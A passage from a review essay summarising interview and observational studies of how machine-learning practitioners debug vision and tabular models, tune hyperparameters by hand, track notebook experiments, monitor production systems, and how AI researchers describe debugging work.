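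Interviewees can probably report fairly reliably who asked for an explanation, what they showed that person and whether the model was approved, but they are less able to judge whether the explanation was correct. An auditor may approve a model because of a persuasive but misleading plot, and the builder will still remember the plot as useful.

One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, who studied how people use his company's products, worried that if enough colleagues say they trust an AI system, others will build on it until there are "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". He also thought that people usually give a terrible answer when asked why they interpreted an image in a certain way. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also suggest that people are often bad at explaining their own judgments.

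Interviewers can get better evidence by asking what people did after they saw an explanation. A builder might have removed a suspicious input, as Patel's interviewee did with the spam features, or added a shape constraint, and then measured the model's accuracy again. To study decisions made with a model's help, researchers would have to record which explanations people saw and compare their decisions with what happened later, ideally including a group that saw no explanations. A doctor who builds hospital models told Hong and colleagues that he wanted a way to find out whether explanations improved decisions.

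## Developers search for faults in neural networks

Most of the models in the interpretability studies used tabular data, where every input has a name, such as age or education. A neural network that classifies photographs takes thousands of pixel values that individually mean little, so a developer can't scan a list of inputs for one that looks wrong. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied how developers look for faults in such networks, first by watching people use a tool and then by interviewing them about a scenario. The interviews revealed more about how developers search.

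### An intern's room classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each. All had worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years. Seven had more than four years' experience building vision models, seven had less, and four had built such models only a few times.

Every participant received the same scenario. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in, and an intern who has since left trained a network to tell five kinds of room apart. The participant has to decide whether the model is ready to use. Participants saw the model's test accuracy, some photographs with its answers, and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the model mistakes each kind of room for each of the others.

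The researchers hid clues in this material that pointed to several faults. The intern had collected bright, professional-looking photographs from the web, but users would take their own pictures at home. Some objects appeared in only one kind of room, so the model might have learned to recognise a television instead of a living room.

Participants had no code to run, so their answers are still self-reports. But they all faced the same problem, which makes their answers easier to compare than memories of 18 different projects.

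The most experienced participants eliminated possible causes in a fairly consistent order. They first checked the network's structure and simple statistics, such as the number of photographs of each room, then how the photographs had been processed and the training settings. They left the content of the photographs until last. One explained that they could guess without looking that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. Another always started by trying several network designs, though they doubted that the design was the main problem.

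Less experienced participants mostly started with the data, because they understood it better than the network. Some wrongly assumed that better data would fix any failure. Patel's expert in 2008 had also started with the data, but because they were confident with algorithms. By 2023 developers could download a ready-made network and swap it for another in minutes, which may be why experts tried swapping the network first.

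Research on ordinary software divides debugging into four steps. A programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause, works out how to test it, runs the test, and then fixes the fault or revises the hypothesis. Most of Balayn and colleagues' participants skipped the two middle steps. They changed something, retrained the model and checked whether it improved.

Only three of the 18 described a more direct test. One, who suspected that the model associated kitchens with the colour white, would cover everything in a photograph that wasn't white. If the model then became more confident that the photograph showed a kitchen, the suspicion was probably right. This test takes seconds, while retraining can take hours and gives weaker evidence. For example, if a developer adds 500 photographs of dark kitchens and accuracy rises, the extra photographs may have helped for reasons unrelated to colour.

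Some experienced participants relied on impressions built up over years. One judged whether a network had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised its training photographs, from the overall look of its heatmaps. This participant considered very small highlighted areas a bad sign, whatever part of the photograph they covered. The researchers didn't check whether this rule works. No participant had been taught a debugging procedure in a course. They had learned to find faults from colleagues, the internet and their own projects, and one said that success was "left to the sensitivity of the expert".

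### What the participants overlooked

The largest problem in the scenario was the difference between the web photographs and the pictures that blind users would take. Only two participants, both very experienced, worried about such differences. Several others dismissed the concern because they would try to collect representative training data anyway. Six participants considered cases where the model is wrong but highly confident, which are hard to notice once people are using the model.

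Many participants also paid little attention to correct answers. Some didn't know, or had forgotten, that a model can get the right answer from an irrelevant clue. Others knew but argued that this doesn't matter if the model does well on photographs like those it will be used on. That argument is reasonable if the developer has such photographs, but the intern's test set came from the web. One participant stopped looking at heatmaps once accuracy reached 99.9%. About three quarters of those with moderate or long experience discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewer raised the subject.

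The earlier study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), shows the same gap when people have a working model to examine. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 practitioners think aloud in hour-long sessions as they used a tool that explained a model's answers with heatmaps and short descriptions.

The model identified ten species of bird. In the training data, every photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no photograph of another species did. The model learned to look for a cactus, so it made mistakes on test photographs of the woodpecker without a cactus. The researchers also planted faults that caused no visible mistakes. For example, the model recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, partly by the water around them, but its answers were right because the test photographs had water too.

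Participants scored one point for finding a fault and a suitable remedy, or half a point for the fault alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and some experienced participants scored seven. These scores are somewhat generous, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with everyone after letting them explore freely. Three experienced participants found fewer than two faults. They were looking for other kinds of problem and didn't want to examine what the model had learned.

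Participants rarely considered the hidden faults unless prompted, although some found one while investigating a visible mistake. One participant decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour. They looked at other species, felt these confirmed the idea, and stopped without working out which colours or species were affected. Only two participants asked how the tool computed its heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise.

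Developers using the tool did check their hypotheses more often than the people in the interviews. The tool could show how often a cactus appeared among the model's right and wrong answers, so a check took a few clicks. This suggests that developers may skip tests partly because testing is usually so much work, but the study had no group without the tool for comparison. The two papers also aren't fully independent, because the tool's designers prepared for the 2022 study with interviews about a similar room classifier, and some of the same people may have taken part in both.

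### Which errors deserve attention

Developers sometimes discover without any explanation tool that a model has learned a spurious correlation. For *ANGLER*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners at Apple. One learned, after showing an app to other people, that the model always gave one particular label to images containing hands. Earlier tests had missed this because hands appeared with that label in both the training and the test data.

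A widely used model has more kinds of error than a team can investigate. The Apple practitioners tried to judge which errors would matter most to users, based on complaints, advice from specialists and their own experience. For each suspected problem, they collected a small set of similar examples and used it to estimate how common and serious the error was, and what caused it. They usually responded by adding training data of the same kind.

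Cabrera, Fu and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, mostly from companies, for *Zeno* (2023). Eleven made up their own inputs to provoke failures, and ten built test sets for failures they suspected. The other eight did no such detailed testing but wanted to, and one blamed the lack of an easy way to set it up. Both research teams were designing software for testing models, so they had a reason to listen for problems that software could solve.

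With these test sets, colleagues can check for a suspected fault again, even if nobody writes down what led to the suspicion. But one practitioner's set grew so large that a limit of five failed tests made it very hard to improve the model.

### Faults that people mention but seldom write down

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, compared written records of faults with what people said in interviews. They first examined 1,059 documents: code changes and bug reports from the software site GitHub, and discussions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Only 149 described a fault specific to neural networks. The researchers then interviewed ten academic researchers and ten practitioners for an average of 37 minutes each, and extracted 226 mentions of faults from the interviews.

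They sorted all 375 into 92 kinds, of which 27, or 29%, came only from the interviews. The most common faults in the two sources were quite different:

| Fault | Cases in written records | Mentions in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Array of numbers has the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Input to a layer has the wrong shape | 16 | 2 |
| Incorrect use of a software library | 10 | 0 |
| Input to a function has the wrong shape | 6 | 0 |
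| Missing step in preparing the data | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong step in preparing the data | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |

Too little training data came up as a fault only in the interviews, not in the written records. So did a whole group of faults in the training process, including running out of memory and failing to add altered copies of the training examples. The researchers created a group for poor-quality training data only after the interviews, because the written records contained so few cases.

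Humbatova and colleagues point out that people can't usually solve these problems by posting a question online. A mismatched array typically stops the program with an error message that a programmer can paste into a forum, but a model with too little data just performs badly. Several interviewees were among the most active answerers on Stack Overflow, and one said that the questions there and the problems working developers face were "two worlds, completely different worlds".

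A survey of 21 other developers suggests that the faults people rarely record are also harder to deal with. Of those who had had trouble with their training data, 78% said the problem took a lot of effort to find and fix. None said this about arrays with the wrong shape. A newcomer who learns from public bug reports will therefore read a lot about faults that are relatively easy to fix.

The researchers searched only public sources, and companies may keep better records internally. They also left out Stack Overflow questions without an accepted answer, and so missed problems that nobody had solved. The 29% is therefore not an estimate of how many faults go unrecorded. In the interviews they asked specifically about training data, network structure and settings, so it isn't surprising that people talked about them. Still, the questions alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 14 to none.

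Humbatova and colleagues also found that the artificial faults two earlier research teams had designed for testing neural networks matched only six of the 92 kinds of fault.

### Checking by hand in 2025

A small interview study, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), suggests that much of this work was still manual several years later. Zohra and Johnson received 228 replies to a sign-up survey, discarded many invalid ones, and had interviewed four people when they published their preliminary results. All four were academic researchers, though one had also worked in industry. Zohra and Johnson chose people who had described a debugging problem clearly and in detail, so they were less likely to hear from those who find such problems hard to describe.

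The interviewees often blamed the input data before the model. They checked the shapes of arrays by hand and printed intermediate values, although they also used software that tracks training. One person wrote scripts that put the details of every failure into a table. Another fixed a network after checking the smallest and largest values in each layer and finding that those in the middle layers were growing out of control.

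One interviewee complained that tutorials teach people how to build models but not what might go wrong. This person distrusted early stopping, which means ending training when a model's error stops falling. Their rule was that a network is still learning as long as its gradients (the calculated directions for correcting it) keep changing. But a network can also keep changing because it is memorising its training data. A rule like this could mislead someone for years if they never write it down for others to question.

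### One silent fault, three explanations

An interviewee in Humbatova and colleagues' study had loaded data with the colour channels first instead of last. The program raised no error, and the interviewee still didn't understand how it had run at all. An invented example shows how such a program can run and how a developer might find the fault.

A developer trains a network to recognise five kinds of room. Each photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. The file lists the red, green and blue values pixel by pixel, but the network needs all the red values first, then all the green, then all the blue. The developer should reorder the numbers but uses a command that only cuts the list into three equal parts.

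The result has the shape the network requires, so the program reports no error. But the "red" part now contains the top third of the photograph in all three colours, the "green" part the middle third, and the "blue" part the bottom third. Training finishes normally, but accuracy on held-out photographs is only 52%. Guessing would give 20%, and similar projects have reached about 80%.

The developer thinks of three possible explanations and three ways to test them. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

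| Explanation | Add thousands of photographs and retrain (days) | Train on just 20 photographs (minutes) | Draw one photograph as the network receives it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few photographs | Accuracy rises | Network learns all 20 | Looks normal |
| Learning rate far too low | Accuracy probably rises | Network fails to learn them | Looks normal |
| Scrambled photographs | Accuracy probably rises | Network learns all 20 | Looks scrambled |

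Adding photographs takes more work than any other test and is the least useful. With a low learning rate, more photographs mean more corrections in each pass through the data, so the model improves. Scrambled photographs still contain some information about brightness and colour, so more of them would probably help too. After several days' work, accuracy might rise to 58%, and the developer would conclude that the model had only needed more data.

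Training on 20 photographs shows whether the network can learn anything in the usual number of steps. This would expose the low learning rate but not the scrambling, because a network can memorise 20 scrambled photographs just as well as 20 normal ones.

The easiest test is to draw a single photograph from the numbers that reach the network. If three parts of a kitchen appear on top of each other in different colours, the developer has found a fault without retraining the model. If the kitchen looks normal, the 20-photograph test can distinguish between the other two explanations. Either way, the developer should retrain the model after the repair, because it may have more than one fault.

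Opening the original file wouldn't reveal this fault, because the kitchen image is damaged later. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023), which regroups Humbatova and colleagues' causes by stage of development, similarly separates badly prepared data from data that goes wrong inside the program. Checking the array's shape by hand, as Zohra and Johnson's interviewees did, wouldn't reveal the fault either, because the shape is correct.

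### Learners debug with ChatGPT

By 2025 developers could also ask an AI assistant for explanations. One of Zohra and Johnson's four interviewees preferred asking ChatGPT to write code over using specialised debugging tools. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) watched eight university students with a basic knowledge of machine learning repair a faulty script. Each student thought aloud during an hour-long session and could use ChatGPT freely.

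The script predicted high incomes from the same census data that Kaur and colleagues had used. Its model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and not a neural network. The researchers had planted three problems:

- The trees had no limit on their complexity, so the model overfitted.
- The script split the data into training and test sets without shuffling it, so the two sets contained different mixes of people.
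- High earners were rare in the data, and the script did nothing to compensate, so the model was bad at recognising them.

Two students dealt with all three problems, four with two, and two with one. The researchers measured the F1 score of each student's model, which is high only when the model finds most of the high earners and rarely labels anyone else a high earner. The original script scored 0.16, and the best the researchers could reach was about 0.32. The students' scores ranged from 0 to 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse.

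The researchers classified every exchange by whether the student or ChatGPT led the work. Students led when they had their own idea and asked for something specific, such as the most important settings of a random forest. ChatGPT led when students asked an open question like "What is wrong with this code?" and followed its suggestions. Four of the five highest-scoring students led in at least half of their exchanges.

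The students who led may have done well because they knew more. Scores on a short machine-learning quiz taken beforehand were very closely correlated with the final F1 scores (*r* = 0.93), while the students' ratings of their own experience were not. Eight people are too few to separate the effect of leading from that of knowledge, so telling a beginner to take charge might not help.

Students who let ChatGPT lead the debugging were more likely to accept bad advice, while those who led it themselves were more likely to ignore good advice. Leading also went wrong when the student's idea was mistaken. One student asked for code to put all the inputs on the same scale, which a random forest doesn't need. ChatGPT supplied it without objecting, and the student did unnecessary work. Broad questions produced lists of possible remedies, sometimes more than ten, and students struggled to choose between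 them. All the students felt they had learned something, but this was mostly details of the code, and they were no more confident about debugging afterwards.

The assistant was GPT-4o mini, a small model that the researchers chose because it was available on free accounts. It could only make suggestions, so the students had to run the code and interpret the results. Newer agents can do the whole search themselves, and researchers at frontier AI companies now use them in their work.

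*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tested such an agent on vision models, some of them deliberately damaged, without telling it which ones. Among the object-detection models, the agent correctly judged three undamaged ones sound and diagnosed at least five damaged ones, but it also judged at least three damaged ones sound. It made only three to five calls in those three cases, compared with eight to 34 for the correct diagnoses, so it may have given up too early. However, it needed only three to eight calls to judge the undamaged models correctly, so a short search isn't always a mistake. Like the developer who stops looking at heatmaps at 99.9% accuracy, the agent had to decide when to stop searching.

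## Engineers who run models in production and tune them by hand

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who run models in live products about how they work. Such an engineer may look after a model for years, whereas the practitioners who examined the room classifier had about an hour with somebody else's. The engineer also hears about it when the model fails, and has to choose which of many possible changes to try next.

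### The engineers and the interviews

The engineers worked in fields ranging from self-driving cars to banking. Six were at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at companies with 100 to 1,000, and six at larger ones. Four were managers. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is a revised account of the same interviews, with more detail about the participants. All 18 had between five and 15 years' experience, and 12 worked in the western United States.

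The researchers recruited participants in six rounds during the 2021–2022 academic year, before ChatGPT came out. In the first round they relied on their own contacts and got too many people from the western United States and from large companies. They then advertised in online communities and looked for people at smaller companies.

Each interview began with a memorable model the engineer had put into use. Some later questions were about experimental judgment, such as "How do you come up with experiment ideas?" and "What fraction of your experiment ideas are good?"

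The researchers labelled 1,766 passages in the transcripts with 600 labels, or about three passages per label. The most widespread label, for data that changes over time, appeared in ten of the 18 interviews. Many of the findings therefore come from a handful of people. To protect privacy, the researchers kept automatic transcripts but no recordings, so they couldn't check for misheard words later.

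### Speed, early checks and old versions

Shankar and colleagues concluded that successful teams pursue three aims. Velocity means testing ideas quickly, for example by going from a new idea to a trained model in a day. Early validation means catching bad ideas and bugs before users see them. Versioning means keeping old models and datasets, so engineers can investigate a failure or switch back to a model that worked.

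These aims often support each other, since a quick test can save months of work on a bad idea. They came into conflict at a retail company where every engineer working on one model had their own slightly modified copy of the notebook that evaluated it. Copying saved time, because teams often add new tests and changes to a shared program have to wait for colleagues' approval. But the engineers ended up with different definitions of a good model.

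In an invented example, Model A correctly predicts 94% of orders from existing customers and 70% of those from new customers, while Model B correctly predicts 93% and 80%. New customers place a fifth of all orders, so overall accuracy is 89.2% for Model A and 90.4% for Model B. If Model A's engineer tests it only on existing customers while Model B is tested on all customers, the team will compare 94% with 90.4% and install the worse model.

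The retailer began to standardise its evaluation. A self-driving car company had already done this, and its engineers had to queue to have their changes tested. The engineer who described the queue thought the delay was worthwhile, because the company would rather hold a model back than release a bad one. A company whose mistakes do less harm might reasonably decide that the delay isn't worthwhile.

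In their 2024 account, Shankar and colleagues replaced validation with "visibility" as one of the three aims, meaning that everyone involved can see how the whole system is doing. Both accounts draw on the same 18 interviews, so the three aims are partly the researchers' interpretation.

### Where ideas come from

Half of the engineers recommended giving a model new information before changing the model itself. Two of them found successful ideas in online chats with data scientists, who knew which measurements tended to correlate with the prediction target. Another engineer did small repairs for other teams so that those teams would help later. A manager in banking kept the model fixed at first so that ideas about the data could be tested faster.

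The most experienced people in Balayn and colleagues' study did almost the opposite, leaving the content of the photographs until last. The two groups' different jobs may explain this. A company that predicts which customers will leave can add a new input, such as the number of complaints, whereas a network that classifies photographs already receives every pixel. Balayn and colleagues' participants were also judging a model they didn't trust, while the production engineers were mostly improving models that already worked.

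### Checking an idea in stages

An engineer first tests a new model on held-out data. Some companies then run it in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions on live data but users don't see them. Next, the company may release the model to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and gradually increase the share.

A manager in advertising told Shankar and colleagues that 40% to 50% of ideas reached an initial launch, and that the company dropped about half of those for legal, privacy or other reasons, leaving 20 to 25 out of every 100. Trying a new input took over three months.

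An engineer who worked on recommendations had noticed that improvements shrink from one stage to the next, and pursued only the ideas with the largest early gains. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because part of an early gain is usually luck.

Each stage can also miss something. Shadow mode can't show whether people like a new set of recommendations, because users don't see them. An engineer in finance had to wait at least two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. Another engineer's company changed its main measure of success halfway through an experiment and cancelled the experiment, although the original measure was improving.

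Most of the teams also changed their test data. At one small company, three people met every week to go through failed predictions, and analysts collected more examples like them for future tests. This makes a failure less likely to happen again, but scores from before and after a change aren't comparable unless somebody retests the older model on the new data.

Even thorough testing can miss a bug. A manager who worked on self-driving cars described a change to the training code that had flipped the correct answers. The mistake would have reduced accuracy only slightly, and the manager could think of no way to catch it except "someone just curiously reading the code". A colleague found it during code review, when engineers read each other's changes. Yet this manager was one of four interviewees who thought code review wasn't very useful. People may judge a check by how often it finds mistakes,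 even if it occasionally finds one that nothing else would.

After several such bugs, engineers became suspicious of results that looked fine. Shankar and colleagues call this "paranoia" and suggest it may be a way of coping. The suspicion may also be useful, since silent bugs give no other warning, but the interviews don't show how often it was right.

### Keeping the processors busy

A second manager in advertising complained about "keeping GPUs warm", which means running as many experiments as the hardware allows. (GPUs are the processors used to train most neural networks.) The manager thought people at large companies felt compelled to use all their processors and didn't think hard enough about which experiment would be most valuable.

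Shankar and colleagues list running many experiments at once among their "anti-patterns", common habits that may cause problems. Four engineers said that keeping track of many simultaneous experiments was too much work. One had stopped testing five ideas at once and felt far more productive working on one a week. If each result takes half an hour to understand, going through 80 overnight runs takes a 40-hour week.

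But the manager in self-driving cars said that the most important measure of a team's performance was its rate of experimentation, and that the most productive colleague was "always trying everything". Both managers could be right if this colleague ran experiments quickly, one after another, and learned from each. The interviews don't settle this, because nobody compared the models that the two approaches produced. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues more cautiously called the habit a "perceived anti-pattern".

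The best approach also depends on the experiments. If ten runs don't depend on each other's results, engineers have little reason to wait between them. Choosing experiments well matters more when processors are scarce, as they can be for researchers at frontier AI companies.

### Explaining a success afterwards

The manager in self-driving cars also said that people commonly try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation for why it works." Three other interviewees described something similar. Shankar and colleagues list this as an anti-pattern too, but conclude that such explanations may not be so bad if they satisfy customers and help a team plan its next experiments. The interviews don't show that the habit does harm, and the 2024 account no longer has a section on it.

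A wrong explanation of why a change worked can waste a team's time. Suppose a shop's sales forecasts improve after an engineer adds the day of the week as an input, and the team decides that the model has learned about weekend shopping. If so, most of the improvement should be at weekends, and the team can check this in minutes, even though the original idea may have been a guess. If Tuesday's forecasts improved just as much, the team needs another explanation before it spends a month adding more inputs about weekends.

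The habit can also mislead interviewers. If they ask why an engineer ran a successful experiment, they could hear the backfitted explanation instead of the original hunch. They would get better evidence by asking before the result is known.

### Knowledge that leaves with a colleague

Seven interviewees described problems with undocumented knowledge, the clearest case of bad practice on the list. At one company, nobody touched certain parts of a system because the developer who understood them had left. Another engineer said of some old, poorly documented models, "I don't have great expectations for what they should be doing." Engineers who don't know how a model normally behaves will find it hard to notice when it behaves strangely.

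One engineer said that even when documents existed, people rarely returned to them. Shankar and colleagues suggest software that would document experiments automatically, particularly the failed ones, because forcing engineers to do it would slow them down.

Some teams pass on this knowledge in person. Engineers take turns being on call, each responsible for problems with a live model for a week or two. Automatic alerts arrive constantly, and one engineer ignored about 90% of them. At an advertising company, new engineers panicked during their first turns because they didn't know where to look, so new hires now follow an experienced colleague until they recognise the patterns. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's study also learned by working beside someone who knew how.

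Engineers make other decisions with little knowledge to guide them. None of the interviewees described a scientific way to decide how often to retrain a model. One said the schedule was "finger to the wind", and another's team started the next training run as soon as the last one finished.

### Why people still tune by hand

Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, seem better suited to automation because a computer can try many combinations and compare the scores. In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) asked why many practitioners still choose them by hand.

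There are three common methods for tuning hyperparameters automatically. Grid search tries every combination from a list. With five values for each of two hyperparameters it takes 25 runs, but with six hyperparameters it takes 5⁶, or 15,625. Random search tries random combinations until the time or money runs out. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to estimate which settings will do well, and divides its runs between promising settings and ones whose performance is still uncertain. It usually needs fewer runs than grid search.

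Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 13 organisations, for half an hour on average. Fourteen worked in academia and six in industry, so most had different jobs from the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study. In a follow-up survey, 71 people answered questions about their methods and goals, but only 31 finished it. Manual tuning was the most common method, followed by Bayesian optimisation. Only about 15% had used just one method.

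The reasons for choosing a method depended on the goal.

| Goal | Survey respondents who had pursued it | Choices that interviewees described | How survey respondents rated the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance | Over 97% | All four methods | Little difference between methods |
| Less computing | 77% | Manual tuning, if they thought they could predict a setting's effect | Bayesian optimisation worked; manual tuning, grid search and random search did not |
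| Less effort | 76% | Manual tuning or grid search, to avoid setting up new software | Grid and random search worked best; manual tuning did not work |
| Understanding the model | 69% | Manual tuning, to test one idea at a time | Manual tuning was very helpful, and Bayesian optimisation also helped |
| Meeting requirements | 63% | Manual tuning, when a requirement was hard to express as a score | Little difference between methods |
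| Satisfying an audience | 58% | Grid search, because other researchers know it | Grid and random search did better than manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation |

The best-supported reason for tuning by hand is to understand the model. Interviewees said they could guess what a setting would do, change it and see straight away whether they were right. One interviewee also tuned by hand to get output that changed smoothly, which is easy to recognise on a graph but hard to express as a score for a computer to maximise.

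The evidence that manual tuning saves effort is weaker. Some interviewees tuned by hand to avoid installing new software, but survey respondents didn't find that manual tuning reduced their work. These findings can both be true, because tuning by hand is easy to start but someone has to attend to every run.

People who thought they understood their model well also expected to find good settings in fewer runs than Bayesian optimisation would need. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no firm evidence that they can, and cite several cases in which automatic methods did better. The researchers didn't test their participants' predictions, and the studies of interpretability tools showed that people can feel sure they understand a model when they don't. But some of the researchers had helped develop automatic methods, which may be why the team treats manual tuning as the choice that needs explaining.

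A few practitioners chose their tuning method for reasons that had little to do with the model. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Two others used grid search because they would have had to explain Bayesian optimisation in their papers. Those papers probably don't mention this reason.

### What a manual run can reveal

Suppose an engineer is training a model to predict how many minutes a delivery will take. The program goes through the training data once, in date order. The engineer tries four learning rates and watches the error during each run.

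| Learning rate | Average error on held-out deliveries | Error during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14 minutes | Jumps two thirds of the way through and stays high |
| 0.01 | 9 minutes | Jumps at the same point, then partly recovers |
| 0.001 | 8 minutes | Rises slightly at the same point |
| 0.0001 | 12 minutes | Falls slowly throughout |

An automatic search that reports only the best setting would return 0.001, with an error of eight minutes. That looks like a success.

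The engineer starts with a learning rate of 0.03, sees the jump and assumes the rate is too high. At 0.01 the jump is smaller but comes at exactly the same point, which suggests something is wrong with the data there. The engineer opens those records and finds that, for one week, the drivers' software entered 9,999 minutes whenever an arrival time was missing. After removing these records and retraining at 0.01, the engineer gets an error of six minutes. The search would have left the bad records in and found the setting that worked best with them.

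One of Hasebrook and colleagues' interviewees tuned by hand for a similar reason. The interviewee had changed a model's whole design and didn't know what problems to expect. Automatic search software can still expose such problems by saving the error curve from every run, but someone has to look at the curves, and they have little reason to when the final score is good.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that people who tune a model by hand, adjusting settings after every result, can end up fitting it to quirks of the data they use to compare versions. An automatic search can do this too, but another researcher can repeat the search with the same software, starting values and range of settings. It is hard to reconstruct how somebody tuning by hand arrived at the final settings.

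### Losing experiments in a notebook

Many data scientists run their experiments in notebooks, which divide code into blocks called cells and show each cell's results below it. They can run the cells in any order, so they can change one step without rerunning the rest.

This also makes it easy to lose track of an experiment. Suppose one cell loads orders, a second removes unusual ones, and a third trains a model and displays an accuracy of 91%. If the data scientist then deletes the second cell, the 91% stays on the screen until somebody reruns the third. A colleague who opens the notebook will see a score that the remaining code can't reproduce.

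Kery, Radensky and colleagues (2018) interviewed 21 data scientists and surveyed 45 for *The Story in the Notebook*. They found that people had trouble keeping detailed histories of their experiments, and also looked at how people tidied their notebooks. Tidying makes a notebook easier to read but can remove the evidence of what didn't work. *Casual Notebooks and Rigid Scripts* similarly describes five participants who mainly kept the code for the approach they reported, not for the ones they had tried earlier.

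A year earlier, Kery, Horvath and Myers had found in *Variolite* that data scientists often built a new analysis from the code for their previous one, and kept old versions informally by copying code or leaving unused code in place. This is quick and keeps the old code available, but a file with several copies of the same function doesn't show which copy produced an earlier result.

*Managing Exploratory Messes in Computational Notebooks* (2019) presents a tool that can recover part of this history from a log of every cell a person has run, in order. The person selects a result, such as a chart, and the tool finds the smallest set of steps that produced it. In the example above, it could recover the deleted cell that removed the unusual orders.

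Finding the relevant part of a complete log is another problem. Myers, Kery and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Effective Foraging by Data Scientists to Find Past Analysis Choices*, point out that even people who keep logs struggle to make sense of many overlapping versions. They designed ways to search a notebook's history and tested them with 15 data scientists, who thought aloud as they worked.

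The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study disagreed about using notebooks in production. One liked being able to rerun a single step when debugging. Another spent a day and a half looking for a bug before discovering that someone had run a notebook with the wrong inputs. The second engineer's company later moved production work out of notebooks.

Many engineers were happy to let tracking software record their settings and scores. These records fill some of the gaps in the student participants' logs from 2008, but they don't show why anyone tried an experiment. Shankar and colleagues add that software can store thousands of experiments without making it clear what the best ones have in common.

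### What teams use but don't record

Teams need other kinds of information once a model is running. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at banks, online shops and technology companies. Each group described incidents with a live model and how they had found the cause. The researchers arranged the answers on a poster of the system and later separated the information teams recorded from the information they used but did not record.

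In five of the seven sessions, people relied on colleagues' unwritten sense of what a correct result looks like. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Participants in only two sessions described turning such knowledge into automatic checks, such as checking that a customer's age is plausible. One of these teams expected a stable share of positive predictions, such as 5%, and knew that a sudden rise to 20% meant something was wrong with either the model or the people it was classifying.

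A check like this doesn't show which of the two has changed. Teams often asked business analysts, who might know about a sales campaign or a supply problem. The teams had no systematic record of such events, so somebody had to ask again each time. One team retrained its model during a temporary event. The model learned the temporary pattern and then did worse when it disappeared.

Teams in five sessions also lacked a diagram of how data moved through their systems. One of these teams spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting several steps earlier. Where teams had a diagram, their software had usually drawn it. One team used its diagram to quickly find a filter that was removing too many records.

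Recording something doesn't ensure that anybody will use it. One team stored every version of its settings but did not automatically compare the dates of the changes with the dates when predictions shifted. The team needed to connect two records it already had, rather than get unwritten knowledge from an expert.

A model's actions can also prevent a team from recording what it needs to know. If a fraud model blocks a payment, the company may never learn whether the payment was honest. Teams in two sessions dealt with this by not acting on the model's predictions for a small group of cases. Others couldn't do this because of regulations or because a missed case would cost too much.

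Much of the missing information is relational in Collins's sense, meaning that someone could write it down. An analyst could record the date of a sales campaign, for example. But people don't always agree on what to write. Data scientists might call a model correct if it flags 10% of cases and 10% are truly positive, while managers might want it to produce a particular number of actions. If the team records only a target of 10%, a newcomer won't know which goal it refers to.

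Leest and colleagues relied on what people said in group sessions and didn't examine the teams' dashboards, alert settings or incident reports. Participants could correct their colleagues' memories, but they may have been reluctant to discuss their own mistakes, especially in the session that included business managers.

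## Researchers at frontier AI companies describe their work

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and keep much of their work secret. Only a few interview studies include their staff. Most of these studies aim to predict whether AI will automate AI research, and the interviewees describe their daily work mainly to explain which parts of it an AI could do.

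### Quick ideas and slow debugging

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers at companies, nonprofits and universities, so not all of them worked at frontier companies. Owen wanted to list the tasks that make up AI research, understand why researchers disagree about automating them, and collect opinions on tests of how well AI can do these tasks.

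Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing good hypotheses. But this seemed to take them little time compared with coding and debugging, which remained a core part of the job even for senior people. Owen couldn't quantify the difference, because people also form hypotheses while reading other research or designing experiments. Researchers who think of an idea while fixing an experiment would probably count that time as debugging.

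One participant had spent at least a month programming variants of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to other words, and sparse versions skip some of the pairs to save computing. Another participant guessed that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. Microsoft's nine-stage workflow did not include a stage for this work.

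Owen showed the participants two sample tasks. In one, an AI would add sparse attention to an existing model, then retrain and test it. In the other, it would repair a program in which simultaneous GPU operations interfered with each other. Six participants thought an AI able to do such tasks without help would automate a substantial share of their working hours. A more sceptical participant thought automating the first task would save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

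One participant said that the hardest bugs produce no error message. The program runs, but the results are mathematically wrong. The participant said an AI that could find the reason would be "infinitely more useful". This researcher could tell that the results were wrong, which isn't always possible.

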